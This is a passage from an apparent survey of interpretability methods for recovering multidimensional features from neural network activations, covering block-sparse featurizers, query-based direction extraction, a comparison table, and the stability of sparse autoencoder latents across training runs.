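*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested a similar method on data whose true features were known. A block-sparse featurizer represents each activation as a sum of contributions from a few learned subspaces. The test data had 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles and helices, which occupy two or three dimensions each. The features' dimensions added up to between 192 and 256, more than the 128 available, so the mixture of subspaces was overcomplete. Each of the 300,000 samples was a sum of four features.

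The featurizer explained on average 77% of the variance of each feature with a single block. An ordinary SAE of the same size explained 36% with a single latent, and up to 65% after the analyst grouped its latents. When features tended to appear together, the featurizer still explained 77%, while the best grouping of SAE latents fell to 59%. Methods that group latents by co-activation group them incorrectly when features are correlated, and blocks of a cumulant would have the same weakness.

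The featurizer split some curved features into two nearly perpendicular blocks, and which features it split changed between training runs. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for each sample raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In other cases, the featurizer combined up to three unrelated line segments in one three-dimensional block, so a learned block does not prove that a feature is multidimensional. One could check by testing whether the block splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Attempts to let the featurizer choose among blocks of one, two and three dimensions all failed.

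The conditions for these results were favourable, because the number of active blocks matched the true number and the blocks were as large as the largest feature. In two vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features still split among several blocks.

### Querying a function

An analyst of a neural network can do more than observe activations, because the network will accept any input. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies what this makes possible. Let

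f(x) = σ₁(v₁ᵀx) + … + σ_J(v_Jᵀx),

where the directions v_j and the response functions σ_j are unknown and J can exceed D. The analyst can choose any x and observe f(x) with a small error.

The Fourier transform of σ_j(v_jᵀx) is concentrated on the line through v_j, so the transform of f is concentrated on J lines. The algorithm searches for these lines by measuring how much of the transform lies in a region and then narrowing the region. It finds, up to sign, every direction whose response is not nearly linear, using a number of queries polynomial in D, J and the other parameters. The directions must not be too close together, and the slopes of the response functions must be bounded. This bound excludes squares, for which rotated directions give the same sum, as we saw earlier.

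The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of x, so it requires neither independence nor sparsity. It identifies the directions to which the function f responds, while ICA and ISA identify the directions along which activations vary. The theorem generally does not apply to the later layers of a deep network, because they are generally not a sum of functions of single directions. It also does not apply to a response that depends on two coordinates together, such as the angle on a weekday circle.

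The function K(t) of a mixture has the same form as f, with the columns a_j as directions. Applying the algorithm to samples would mean estimating K from them. The theorem requires small errors over a wide range of t, and the number of samples needed to estimate K accurately typically grows exponentially with the distance from t = 0. Liu also cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions in general from passively observed pairs of x and f(x).

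The table compares what the methods assume and guarantee.

| Method | Main assumptions | Overcomplete subspaces | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distances (Huang and Hahn) | Orthogonal subspaces, independent groups | No | None |
| ICA (Liu and Han) | Independent non-Gaussian directions | No | Only if the mixture is not overcomplete |
| Sparse dictionaries (Peng and colleagues) | Few active features, all combinations occur | Single directions only | Uniqueness for an exact fit |
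| Subspace-aware SAEs (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Few active features, nearly orthogonal subspaces | Yes | Recovery of one isolated feature |
| Block-sparse featurizers (Jerpelea and Ananthram) | Few active blocks of fixed size | Yes | None |
| Queries (Liu) | Function is a sum of responses to single directions | Single directions only | Recovery in polynomial time |

### Subspaces that recur across training runs

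If an SAE uses many latents to cover a plane, their directions may change between training runs while the plane stays the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts this pattern for groups of latents that are active together, but doesn't test it.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initialisation. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

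The unstable latents of different runs occupy similar subspaces, but the effective dimension of these subspaces is 59–65% of D (roughly 450 to 500), so the result doesn't identify planes. Subspaces this large also overlap a great deal by chance. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains on average 60% of any vector's squared length, so the overlap between runs is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds this.

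A simulation shows that planes could produce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features along generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the generic directions in almost every run, but the directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The learned subspaces were still more similar between runs than chance would predict. The researchers caution that this does not prove that unstable latents in real models have the same cause.

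Recurrence is still a useful check, because it can reveal failures that are easy to miss when the explanations are readable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, yet automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well. To look for planes that recur, one would group the latents within each run and compare the groups' projection matrices between runs, using groups of random directions as a baseline.
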